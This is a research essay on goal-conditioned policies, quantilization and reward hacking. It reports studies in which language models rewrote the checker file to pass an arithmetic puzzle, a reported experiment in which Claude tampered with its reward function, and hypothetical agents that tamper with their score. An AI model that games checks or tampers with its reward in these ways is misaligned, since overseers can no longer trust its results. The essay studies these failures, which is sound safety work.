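Another game shows that a conditioned policy may pass over the action most likely to fulfil the request. Behind the left door are ten glass boxes, one of which visibly holds a prize. Behind the right door, a coin toss decides whether the player gets a prize. Past players chose the doors equally often, and those who went left opened a box at random. They won 10% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. Among the episodes that ended with a prize, the left door accounts for

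(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/6

A policy asked for a prize therefore goes left one time in six. Once there, it always opens the winning box, because every recorded winner did. The rest of the time it takes the coin toss, so it wins only 58% of the time overall. A policy that pursued the prize would always go left, because that would guarantee a win. This policy usually doesn't, because it learned how often to go left from the results of past players, and it would do much better behind the left door than they did.

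*On Goal-Models* is a February 2026 essay about how to describe the goals of intelligent agents. A comment on it says that one flaw of the Decision Transformer is that its actions depend heavily on implicit predictions about how later actions will be chosen, and these predictions can be badly wrong. The comment adds that the model contains no utility function, and that a user can't necessarily get an estimate from it of how likely it is to reach the goal.

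In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2026) study a structural flaw in conditioned policies that they call incoherence, and prove that retraining a model on its own actions reduces it and raises the return. In the game with the prize, each round of retraining on the policy's own wins doubles the ratio of left to right, from 1:5 to 2:5, then to 4:5. After nine rounds, the policy goes left 99% of the time. It then acts almost exactly like a policy that pursues the prize, although each round only trained it to imitate winners.

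The remaining premise, that a system's goal is whatever it chooses its actions to produce, depends on how one defines a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural definition from MacDermott and colleagues. By this definition, a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes for that thing. For example, a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese is more goal-directed towards cheese than one that wanders at random.

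One of their objections concerns how finely to describe the goal. A tennis player who wins may have been trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Likewise, a policy that goes to the cellar's large box when asked for 8 might be trying to earn 8 points, to make the number in its input come true, to reach that particular box, or to play like past players who earned 8. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods for detecting goals in a network's internal activity have the same problem. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system.

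Even if they are right, some descriptions predict the policy's behaviour better than others. Their predictions differ when the requested reward is low, when the reward is changed, and when the policy has a chance to tamper with the score.

### A request for a low return

When asked for 2 points, a policy trained on the small game goes to a small box, even though it could have collected 8 points. It therefore has no standing goal of collecting as much reward as possible. Kumar and colleagues explain that training has this result because actions that lead to mediocre returns are "optimal" supervision for a mediocre policy.

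The trained policy goes left three times in four because past players with a return of 2 did. This preference is evidence of imitation rather than pursuit of a total of exactly 2. Each door leads to a small box that brings the return to 2, so a policy with only that goal would have no reason to prefer one door.

Another way to distinguish the two is to see what the policy does when it reaches the requested total early. A policy that pursued the total would stop collecting reward. The four-legged robot that Tanaka and colleagues tested kept walking, as one would expect if it was imitating robots that did the same. However, its network made little use of the request, so a network that used it fully might behave differently.

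### A reward function that changes after training

Suppose the designers change the contents of the large boxes after training, so that the hall's holds 8 points and the cellar's holds 5. Going left for the large box now returns 8, and going right for it returns 4. The policy still goes right when asked for 8, which earns it 4, and left when asked for 4, which earns it 8, so it now earns less when asked for more.

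This doesn't prove that the policy wasn't pursuing points, because a person who wanted 8 points but hadn't heard about the change would make the same mistake. A fair test must reveal the new contents, for example by putting numbers on the boxes, and check that the policy can use such numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that corrects for an agent's abilities in this way. It measures those abilities, then compares the agent's behaviour with the best it could achieve with them.

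Whether a policy learns to use the numbers depends on the training data. If the boxes held the same points in every recorded game, the numbers would not help predict what players did, so training would not push the network to use them. If the contents varied and players responded to them, the network would have to combine the numbers with the request to predict their moves, and it might then handle an arrangement it had never seen. Nauman and colleagues gave an agent this kind of varied training by using many reward rules, and it can adjust to related objectives without more training.

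A policy could also detect a change from the rewards it receives. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, gives the example of a two-armed bandit whose winning arm sometimes switches. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull one arm and keeps pulling it after a switch, until further training slowly changes its choice. A network that has memory and receives its past rewards can learn to change arms after about five failures in a row, without further weight updates. The Decision Transformer's context also reveals past rewards, so it could learn to adapt if its training data came from players who adapted.

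Such a policy would behave as if it pursued the requested return under the kinds of change its data covered, but it could still fail under a new kind.

### An option to tamper with the score

Suppose the small game's entrance has a lever that writes 8 on the scoreboard and ends the game without the player opening a box. None of the 80 recorded players pulled it, so by Bayes' rule a perfectly trained policy never pulls it when asked for 2, 4 or 8. A real network might give the lever a small probability, but training does not specifically teach it to connect the lever with 8.

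A policy that pursued the score and understood the lever could get 8 either from the boxes or by pulling the lever. A clearer test would request 20 points, more than the boxes can supply, and use a lever that can set the score to any number, so that only the lever could fulfil the request. If a policy pulled it at the first opportunity when asked for 20, but not when asked for 2, that would be good evidence that it pursued the score.

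The policy's behaviour changes once some recorded players have pulled the lever. The data contain ten honest episodes with a return of 8. Adding one lever episode labelled 8 makes the policy pull the lever 9% of the time when asked for 8. Ten such episodes raise this to 50%, and 90 raise it to 90%. If the lever writes 100 instead, a perfectly trained policy needs only one lever episode to always pull the lever when asked for 100, and it never pulls it when asked for 8.

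The policy would copy any other habit of the players who scored 100 as readily as it copies their cheating, though an observer might think it had discovered cheating and come to prefer it. If the designers labelled episodes with the points taken from boxes instead of the scoreboard total, the lever episodes would become examples of how to earn 0, and a request for 8 would never lead to the lever.

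Tampering can also affect the request during an episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the Decision Transformer as a closed-loop controller because the program subtracts each observed reward from the remaining target. Suppose the user asks for 8, the policy enters the cellar, and a fault adds 6 points to the reported reward. The report is +5 instead of −1, so the target falls from 8 to 3 and the policy opens the small box. The scoreboard shows the requested 8 at the end, but the player has earned only 2.

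The policy therefore tracks the number on the scoreboard, even though it did nothing to change that number. By contrast, a bonus on the way in would give a reward maximizer no reason to leave 9 points in the large box.

### Getting a return or resembling those who got it

In 2022 the researcher Sam Marks and Branwen disagreed about how quickly a return-conditioned policy would adopt a newly discovered trick. Marks had suggested in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that models like the Online Decision Transformer could be conditioned on returns at a fixed percentile of recent episodes. New behaviour might then take a long time to become common.

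In the discussion, Marks described a model that stores 10,000 episodes and conditions on returns in the top 5%. By chance, one of those episodes contains reward hacking that earned far more than any other episode. If the retrained policy always hacked, it would predict the other 499 episodes in the top 5% very poorly. Marks concluded that training would only slightly increase the probability of hacking.

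Branwen expected a sudden change because a large network learns a model of its environment, so one experience might be enough to change its strategy, just as a rat may go straight to a new feeding place after finding food there once. Branwen also argued that the network doesn't store the exact distribution of past returns. If nearly all scores are close to 100 and then one is 10,000, the network learns that much higher scores are possible, and its estimate of a top-5% score might move close to 10,000.

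Marks replied that the program does keep past episodes, and that it calculates the target from them instead of having the network estimate it. Marks said Branwen was imagining a policy that, given a return R, tries to maximize the probability of getting R. An Online Decision Transformer instead learns to imitate past episodes that got R. Marks added that even if it planned internally, it should plan to behave in the way typical of that return.

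Marks's description of the training objective is correct. The two descriptions predict different behaviour in the prize game, where a policy that maximized its chance of a prize would always go left, while one that resembled past winners would go left one time in six. In Marks's example, a perfectly trained policy would hack in 1 of 500 episodes.

This does not guarantee slow change for long. If the policy then produced 10,000 new episodes, about 20 would contain the hack, and all of them would be in the top 5%. The next policy would hack 4% of the time, the one after that 80%, and the one after that every time. These figures assume that each batch replaces the old one and that hacking always gives a top score. If the program had asked for the hack's exact return instead, the first retrained policy would already hack every time. Branwen is also right that a few training updates may not produce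 a network that matches the recorded frequencies.

### Predicting actions by searching for them

Marks's account describes which predictions training favours, but doesn't establish how a network makes them. Suppose a capable network is trained on records of strong chess players and asked for a win. To predict the next move in an unfamiliar position, it might look several moves ahead for a way to win, because the players did so. It would then contain a process that searches for the requested result. In a new situation, this search might find a way to win that no recorded player had used.

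If so, a policy trained only to resemble past winners would also pursue winning. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that runs its own optimization process. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* acknowledges that generative modelling does not address many concerns about them. It also describes a hypothetical model that imitates people by planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world. If it began to plan four steps ahead, its behaviour might change in a direction that people don't expect. Marks thought the result would probably not look too strange.

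Training limits this kind of search when the recorded players were unskilled or lucky. In the prize game, a network that searched for the surest way to win might go left with 99% probability. Only a sixth of past winners went left, so its average loss on their first moves would be about 3.84, compared with 0.45 for a network that matched their frequencies. Training would therefore favour a network that predicted what ordinary winners do, even if it used some search to make its predictions.

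If every recorded winner had gone left, both networks would have a loss close to zero. The more skilful the recorded players are, the harder it is to tell from the data whether a network imitates them or pursues the same result. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether particular networks have the capacity to search, and whether search predicts the recorded actions better than simpler rules do.

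Branwen argues that larger models do more implicit planning, and that a language model could also write out a plan before acting. The chess example makes it plausible that such models search, but it doesn't show that they search for ways to get the requested return. A network could search for a good chess move and use the return label only to estimate how strong the player is.

### What Turner's thesis covers

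Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is about standing goals. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. By this definition, an agent that puts rubbish in a bin is a reward optimizer if it would rather press its own reward button than tidy up. The agent does not need to represent reward explicitly.

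Since Turner limits the thesis to model-free policy-gradient methods, it doesn't strictly apply to return-conditioned policies. But some of the reasoning behind it does.

Turner points out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects. In the small game, a label of 8 always accompanies the cellar's large box, so training on that label can't show whether the network has learned about points or about the box.

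Another of Turner's arguments applies less well to return-conditioned policies. Turner asked why an agent putting rubbish away would come to think about reward any more than about the blue wall in the room. In return-conditioned training, the requested reward is part of the input and helps predict the action, so the network must represent it to fit the data. The network can do this without representing reward as something to obtain.

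Branwen objects that Turner's thesis covers an unimportant class of algorithms. A program that searches possible futures for the highest reward does optimize reward, and a policy-gradient method can produce a network that does something similar, as in the bandit with the switching arm. Branwen concludes that a training method that doesn't itself plan for reward may still produce a policy that does.

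Turner agrees that a direct search on reward optimizes for reward, but disagrees with Branwen about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines search with a network's estimates of how good each position is. Turner says that such a system may be optimizing for things that went along with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces, because most of its power comes from the learned estimates. Branwen considers the estimates a shortcut, and argues that with enough search the program would correct them and converge on the true reward. For Turner, whether a system optimizes for reward depends on how much of its computation is run-time search. By that criterion, a small network that maps a request straight to an action is not a reward optimizer, while a large one that searches internally might be.

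In a later essay, Turner defends the thesis by distinguishing two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to do well on a task, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the function that calculates it. Turner argues that language models game specifications a great deal but almost never optimize reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its reward function, but Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

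This is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper, but as Turner notes, a system could also optimize reward without tampering. Its written reasoning would not be enough to show whether it does. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, it might value reward itself or see it as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how people write about AI.

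Turner also concedes that the 2022 essay was wrong to assume that a system would not know about reward early in training, so training could not reinforce thoughts about it. Language models learn the concept during pretraining, and Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than before. Turner still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously from standard reinforcement learning. To be a counterexample, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over task completion in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, and also try to influence the signal itself.

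The concession matters for language models trained with reward labels, because they learned in pretraining how people try to get high scores. Turner suggests creating a reward optimizer on purpose in a similar way, by telling a language model to complete tasks in order to maximize reward, then training it on the results, perhaps without the instruction. The usual label gives the score an answer received, without indicating that anyone was trying to get it. Whether a model treats such a label differently from an instruction to maximize reward is an empirical question.

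### Inside a small Decision Transformer

Bloom and Colognese (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, examined how one network turns a requested return into behaviour. The agent moves around a small grid with a green goal square and obstacles that move at random. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. Walking into a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, with a smaller reward the longer it takes. Surviving to the end of the episode without reaching the goal earns 0.

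The training data came from a PPO agent at various stages of learning. After trying several sizes, Bloom and Colognese chose a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes the result. The policy received only the requested return and its current view, with no memory. The researchers left out layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, so they could split each decision into contributions from the network's parts.

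They found different behaviour at three requested returns:

| In front of the agent | Request −1 | Request 0 | Request 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | avoids it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Obstacle | walks into it | avoids it | avoids it |
| Goal square | avoids it | avoids it | enters it |

The achieved return roughly matched the requested return at −1, 0 and near 1, but the curve between these points was S-shaped instead of straight. Requests between −1 and 0 never occurred in training. For low positive requests, the policy earned more than it was asked for, such as about 0.8 when asked for 0.3. To earn 0.3, it would have had to delay reaching the goal by the right number of steps, and the data contained few examples of late arrivals.

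Bloom and Colognese then removed one component at a time, replacing its output with its average:

- **Without head 0**, the policy entered the goal from above when asked for −1.
- **Without head 1**, it walked into obstacles when asked for 0.9.
- **Without the MLP**, it approached the goal from the left when asked for −1.

The MLP also strengthened the effects of both heads. The researchers describe what the network learned as combinations of a request and a feature of the view that together lead to an action, such as "high request, obstacle ahead, don't go forward".

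Head 1 shows how such a rule can work. A head that attends to the requested return pushes the decision towards moving forward. If there is an obstacle ahead, head 1 attends to the view instead, which removes that push and adds one against moving forward. The study found no step in which the network compared the likely returns of different actions, though its methods were not designed to rule out such a step.

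Some of the policy's behaviour came from how the researchers had encoded the grid. They represented objects by numbers, with 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so the network's input for an obstacle was three quarters of its input for the goal. Early versions avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, until the researchers gave the final steps of episodes more weight in training. The encoding also made the network strongly avoid walls, which may be why the policy didn't walk into one when asked for −1. Walking into a wall would have been an easy way to earn −1, so a policy that pursued −1 by any available means would have done that too.

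The study gives direct evidence that the policy tracks an outcome, and it partly explains how the command produces that outcome. The policy's deliberate failures are also evidence against it having a standing goal of high reward. The tests used the same kind of grid and the same reward rule as training, so they provide little evidence about whether the policy would pursue a requested return in new circumstances. The goal was always green and always in the corner, so "get reward", "reach green" and "go to the corner" all predicted the same behaviour.

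Bloom and Colognese call the work a proof of concept and say it isn't rigorous evidence. They chose settings to make the network easier to interpret, and consider their success only weak evidence that the same methods would work on larger models. A single-layer network with no memory also has little capacity for the kind of search Branwen had in mind.

### Tests for pursuit and standing goals

Testing whether a policy pursues the requested return requires a situation in which imitation and pursuit predict different actions. Bloom and Colognese suggest moving the goal square and changing the colours of objects. Researchers could also vary how many points each colour is worth, display the values, and hold some combinations back from training. If the policy then achieved requested returns by routes that no recorded player had used, it would be pursuing the return, at least within that family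 of games. Games like the one with the glass boxes would add a numerical check, since a policy that imitates would go left one time in six, while one that pursues the return would always go left.

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* proposes testing for tampering in a small simulated garden, where an agent earns reward for watering tomatoes. The agent can also put a bucket on its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. Experimenters would first train the agent on demonstrations in which people never use the bucket, and check that it behaves as intended. They would then let it learn from its own episodes, and record when it first uses the bucket and how quickly this becomes common. If the agent used the bucket before its data contained any examples of this, and did so mainly when asked for high returns, it would probably be pursuing the score. Imitation would be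 the simpler explanation if it used the bucket only in proportion to how often the data showed it.

Researchers could test for a standing goal by giving the policy a way to change the request. Suppose a switch changes the user's requested reward to 8, and the training data include the switch's effects, with past players using it equally often at every request. If the policy imitates those players, it will also use the switch equally often at every request. A policy with a standing goal of high reward would use it whenever the request was low, while a policy with a standing goal of matching the user's original request would not use it.

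## Whether asking for a good score is safer than maximizing it

A score rarely measures exactly what people want, so a system that maximizes it may exploit the score's flaws. A user of a return-conditioned policy can instead ask for a score that people regularly reach by honest means. Sam Marks argued in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* that this should be safer. The researcher Charlie Steiner made a similar argument about language models in December 2022.

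### The case for imitating good scorers

Marks compares two ways of generating a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's "cat" score, the result is a jumble of whiskers and ears. A model trained on captioned pictures and asked for "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it imitates pictures with that caption. Marks expects a similar difference between a policy that maximizes a score and one that imitates people who scored well.

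Suppose the score for a household task ignores broken vases, but the people who demonstrated the task never broke any. A policy that imitates the best demonstrations probably won't break vases either. It also probably won't hack its reward, deceive people or resist shutdown, as long as the demonstrators did none of these. Training on a fixed record also avoids accidents that a learner might cause by experimenting. Marks calls these arguments suggestive sketches and notes that other kinds of imitation learning share some of the advantages.

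Steiner was concerned with human raters, whose biases a model can exploit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes a model towards the highest rating, whereas asking for a rating that people regularly get should lead to less exploitation. Steiner still expected some exploitation, with more at higher requested scores, and was unsure how much the approach would help with systems that act in the real world.

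Copying people limits a policy's ability, since it can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore proposed letting the policy learn from its own episodes, as the Online Decision Transformer does. The method also needs people who can demonstrate the task safely, whereas human feedback only requires people who can judge the results. Safe demonstrations are plausible for tending a kitchen but less so for managing a power grid.

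### Three ways to set the request

Marks's simplest option is to ask for a fixed score that the user would be happy with. A system given such a target resembles a *satisficer*, an agent that is content once it expects to reach a certain level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. The essay argues that such an agent may turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer would also reach the target.

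Branwen raised a related problem in the discussion of Marks's essay. A hack that gives full control over the score could guarantee any number, so a policy that maximizes its chance of hitting a modest target might still use the hack. Both objections assume a system that searches for any way to reach the number rather than only imitating past episodes.

The second option, which Marks preferred, is to request a percentile of past scores, such as the top 10%, which makes the system a *quantilizer*. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the problem with maximizers through the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because its instructions don't count that as a harm.

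Let p₀(τ) be the probability of an episode τ in the baseline, and let q be the fraction that the quantilizer samples from. Its own probability p(τ) then satisfies

p(τ) ≤ p₀(τ) / q

The average of any harm measure that is never negative can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q, even if the score leaves that harm out. If people cause a serious accident once in a million episodes, a policy that samples from their top 10% causes one at most once in 100,000 episodes. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest expected score of any policy that obeys such a limit.

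The limit has to apply to whole episodes, because if a program picked each action from the top 10%, an episode of 20 steps could become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as before. A comment on Marks's essay points out that actions that each look human can then add up to a plan no human would follow.

Conditioning on the return of the whole episode avoids this in a game without chance. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the requested return g multiplies each action's probability by P(g | s, a) / P(g | s). Without chance, the numerator at one step equals the denominator at the next, so multiplying the factors over the episode leaves only 1 / P(g | s₁), where s₁ is the starting state. With random outcomes, the factors no longer cancel this way, and some episodes can exceed the limit.

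### Exponential weighting and the KL penalty

Marks's third option favours high scores without setting a threshold. It uses the same exponential weighting as Kumar and colleagues' reward-conditioned policies:

p\*(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ)

R(τ) is the episode's score, and a smaller λ favours high scores more strongly. This policy is also the one that maximizes

E_p[R] − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline. To see why, let Z be the sum that makes the probabilities in p\* add up to 1. Taking logarithms of p\* and substituting gives

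E_p[R] − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀) = λ log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the second is never positive. The total is therefore highest when p equals p\*.

Developers who train language models from human feedback commonly use this penalty. In principle, they can get the same result from a return-conditioned model by drawing its requests as Kumar and colleagues' formula prescribes, but again only if the environment involves no chance. According to another comment on Marks's essay, the exponential otherwise makes the policy too optimistic, so that it acts as if chance events will always go in its favor.

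Marks was more nervous about this option, because a high enough score can make an action likely no matter how rarely the demonstrators took it. This version has the same optimum as penalized reinforcement learning, so it could be safer only if the two methods behave differently when training is imperfect.

### When one recorded episode in a hundred is a hack

The three options give very different results when the record already contains reward hacking. Suppose the record holds 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them, people did the task honestly, and the score equals the real value. These scores are spread evenly over 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, with 99 episodes at each. The other ten episodes are hacks that scored 100 but have a real value of 0.

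With a perfectly trained policy and no chance in the environment, the requests give:

| Request | Hacks | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy the record) | 1% | 45.6 | 44.6 |
| Exactly 100, the maximum | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Exactly 90 | 0% | 90 | 90 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 91 | 81 |
| Top 1% | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Exponential, λ = 10 | 15% | 86.5 | 71.7 |
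| Exponential, λ = 2 | 94% | 99.4 | 5.7 |

Asking for the maximum selects only hacks. Asking for the top 10% makes hacks ten times as common as in the record, the most the quantilizer's limit allows. It still nearly doubles the real value. Asking for exactly 90 does best here because no hack happened to score 90. If all ten hacks had scored 90, they would make up 9% of the episodes with that score.

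The size of the hack's score makes no difference to a percentile request. If the hacks had scored 200, the top 10% would contain the same episodes as before, but exponential weighting with λ = 10 would choose a hack more than 99.9% of the time.

Russo's formula for raised thresholds also covers flawed scores. If we treat each kind of episode as a single action, the formula's alignment term (the correlation between advantages under the score and real advantages) is 0.44 when we ask for the top 10% and −0.15 when we ask for the maximum. Asking for the maximum therefore gives a lower real value than that of the recorded episodes.

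One objection is that requesting a high score selects whatever hacks the data contain. One reply is to keep q, the top-scoring fraction of episodes that the request targets, much larger than the share of hacks, but that requires knowing roughly how common hacks are. If a tenth of the recorded episodes were hacks and they scored highest, the top 10% would contain nothing else. The other reply is to remove the hacks before training, which requires a way to recognise them.

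### Evidence that moderate selection helps

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a limit on how much a quantilizer can lose. An agent explores N states, up to k of which report a false reward, then picks at random among the states whose reported reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is set well, its average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

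1 − (1 − √(k/N))²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. An agent that maximizes the reported reward can fall short by almost 1 under the same conditions. The proof assumes that the agent can stay in any state and that many states have high true rewards.

Some kinds of randomness don't help. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and every other action leads to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. A quantilizer that picks among states chooses the honest one half the time. A return-conditioned policy trained on random play would do worse, because with 100 actions, 99% of the high-scoring episodes would end in the corrupt state, and the policy would copy them. The quality of the baseline therefore matters as much as the percentile.

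Studies of *best-of-n*, in which a model produces n answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one, also support moderation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as this selection gets stronger, true quality can rise up to a threshold and then fall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a cause of this in robot policies. With more candidate actions, the top-scoring action was more often one that the scorer had overrated. The paper tests softer selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring actions to reduce the effect of any single overrated one.

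The closest test of matching a good score against maximizing it comes from Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. For each prompt x, they had a human-written answer y_d and trained a language model to minimize

(R(x, y) − R(x, y_d))²

where R is the reward model's score and y is the model's answer. An answer that scores higher than the human's is penalized just like one that scores lower. The model learned by PPO, so this tests a moderate target without the imitation that return conditioning adds.

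In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters continued the openings of positive film reviews. Maximizing a sentiment classifier's score gave almost perfect results on that score, but another language model, acting as judge, rated the text's naturalness close to 0. Matching the human scores produced text that was about as natural as text from ordinary fine-tuning and more often positive. A well-chosen KL penalty also worked, but finding it took many training runs.

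The second task was writing summaries, with a better reward model:

| Training | Reward score | Factuality | Naturalness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 4.14 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Maximize the score | 5.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 95 |
| Match human scores | 4.17 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 138 |
| Match human scores and lengths | 4.23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 39 |

Maximizing the score did no visible harm here, so there was none for the moderate target to prevent. But matching only the score produced summaries more than three times as long as the human ones, and Rita and colleagues had to add length as a second target. A modest score doesn't make behaviour human-like in ways the score doesn't measure. Marks's argument relies on imitation to do that.

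Marks proposed experiments that would test the whole idea. One would use the simulated garden in which an agent can put a bucket on its head. Another would repeat a study in which training against a frozen reward model eventually produced summaries that people disliked, and measure how quickly this happens with a percentile request. A third would check whether the policy discovers a known trick for unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert. No results seem to have been published.

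### Hacks that spread through repeated training

Even if the demonstrations are clean, a policy that learns from its own episodes may find a hack by accident. If the policy imitates exactly, asking for a score in the top 10% makes a top-scoring hack ten times as common each round, so a hack that starts in 1% of episodes spreads to all of them in two rounds.

As a safeguard, Marks suggested always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human episodes. Suppose these contain no hacks. A pool of 10,000 episodes would then hold 5,000 human episodes and 5,000 new ones, of which 50 would be hacks. All 50 would be in the top 1,000, so the next policy would hack 5% of the time. The two policies after that would hack 25% and 100% of the time. The safeguard cuts the growth factor from 10 to 5, which delays constant hacking by one round.

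For a top-scoring hack, the growth factor is

(1 − m) / q

where m is the human share of the data. It falls below 1 only if more than 90% of the data is human, and that would hold back a useful new strategy just as much. Marks's other safeguard is human feedback. If people find a fraction d of the hacks and give them low scores, the factor is multiplied by 1 − d. With half the data human, they would have to catch more than 80% of the hacks to stop the growth.

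*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a few hacks can spread in language models. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file for its answer and the file that checks it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the numbers or rewriting the check.

Researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed an automatic check. About 1.2% of these were hacks, though o4-mini had not been told to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on this set, then trained them with GRPO to pass the check. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate rose from nearly zero to 96%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero. In some models, hacks replaced honest solutions.

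The fine-tuning stage, a form of success conditioning, produced little hacking on the puzzle by itself. The large increase came from the reward-maximizing stage that followed. This fits Marks's prediction that finishing with a policy-gradient method would probably ruin the safety advantages of imitation. The result doesn't show whether repeated imitation with a percentile request would have spread the hacks more slowly.

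When the hacks were removed before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B hardly hacked at all during reinforcement learning. It solved about 78% of the puzzles without hacking, more than with any other remedy tested.

### Whether conditioning preserves variety

Steiner also expected conditioned models to give more varied answers. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answer, while a conditioned model reproduces the whole range of answers that earned the requested rating.

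A commenter on Steiner's post doubted this, citing OpenAI's text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained that model to imitate highly rated samples, yet its answers varied so little that people wrongly blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. Steiner replied that if the samples came from the model itself, the training might have been equivalent to a step of reinforcement learning. The commenter saw no particular reason to believe this, and thought too much fine-tuning of any kind was a more likely cause of the low variety.

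Steiner's reply is sound in principle, because a gradient step on a model's own successes is a REINFORCE step. But it weakens the case for conditioning when training is repeated, because that also uses the model's own samples. The text-davinci-002 example doesn't test return conditioning directly, since that model had no label for low-rated text. Steiner acknowledged never having seen anyone check whether models trained with score labels lose variety.

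The commenter also objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't produce the highest possible score, since developers check for answers that trick the reward model. The practical comparison is therefore between a moderate request and a maximizer that developers stop in time. Developers need a measure of quality other than the score to know when to stop the maximizer, and they need to know which scores people reach honestly to choose a moderate request.

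### Unfamiliar situations

The policy may also stop behaving like a human in situations its training data doesn't cover. In reply to Marks, Branwen noted that a policy trained on people who keep away from vases has no examples of what to do next to one. If it drifts too close, its behaviour may become erratic. ALVINN's designers faced the same problem when their van approached the edge of the road.

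Marks answered that the image generator DALL-E 2 still drew normal-looking pictures when given gibberish, and that GPT-3 continued nonsense questions with ordinary-looking text. Marks took this as weak evidence that such models stay predictable even when they are no longer competent. The evidence is weaker still for robots and software agents, because an agent's mistake changes the situation in which it acts next, while an odd picture doesn't affect the next one, and because even an ordinary action can be harmful in the wrong place.

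A user can also request a score that no demonstrator reached. The model then has no human behaviour to imitate, so the user loses the protection that Marks described. Marks also warned that a model may assign harmful behaviour only slightly different probabilities from good behaviour. In that case, staying close to human data would do very little to rule out harmful behaviour.

### Labels for bad behaviour that are absent in use

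Developers can also use labels to separate bad behaviour from normal use. In *inoculation prompting*, they train the model with an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You give dangerous financial advice", and leave it out when people use the model. The model should learn to connect the behaviour with the instruction. Korbak and colleagues used a "bad" token for a similar purpose, but they also put a "good" token in the prompt at run time. Harris and colleagues contrast inoculation, which tries to keep bad behaviour out of normal use, with their evaluator labels, from which the model is supposed to generalize to a better evaluator.

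Khalifa and colleagues tested inoculation on the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B by telling it during reinforcement learning to exploit the loophole. Without that instruction at test time, hacking almost disappeared. But the share of puzzles the model solved honestly fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalizing hacks during training, or removing them beforehand, kept that share higher.

Later results are less encouraging. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model trained without inoculation exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under a test prompt that matched its training prompt. With inoculation, the average rate ranged from 23.3% to 45.1% across four test prompts, with large uncertainties. The paper calls the protection partial and inconsistent. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites another 2026 study that also found only partial protection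 against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It adds that part of the benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt, regardless of what the prompt asks for.

Users can also bring back the misaligned behaviour by typing the training instruction. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice, using inoculation prompting with clean examples mixed in. When a user typed the instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the informative tests. This matters in practice because they report that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6.

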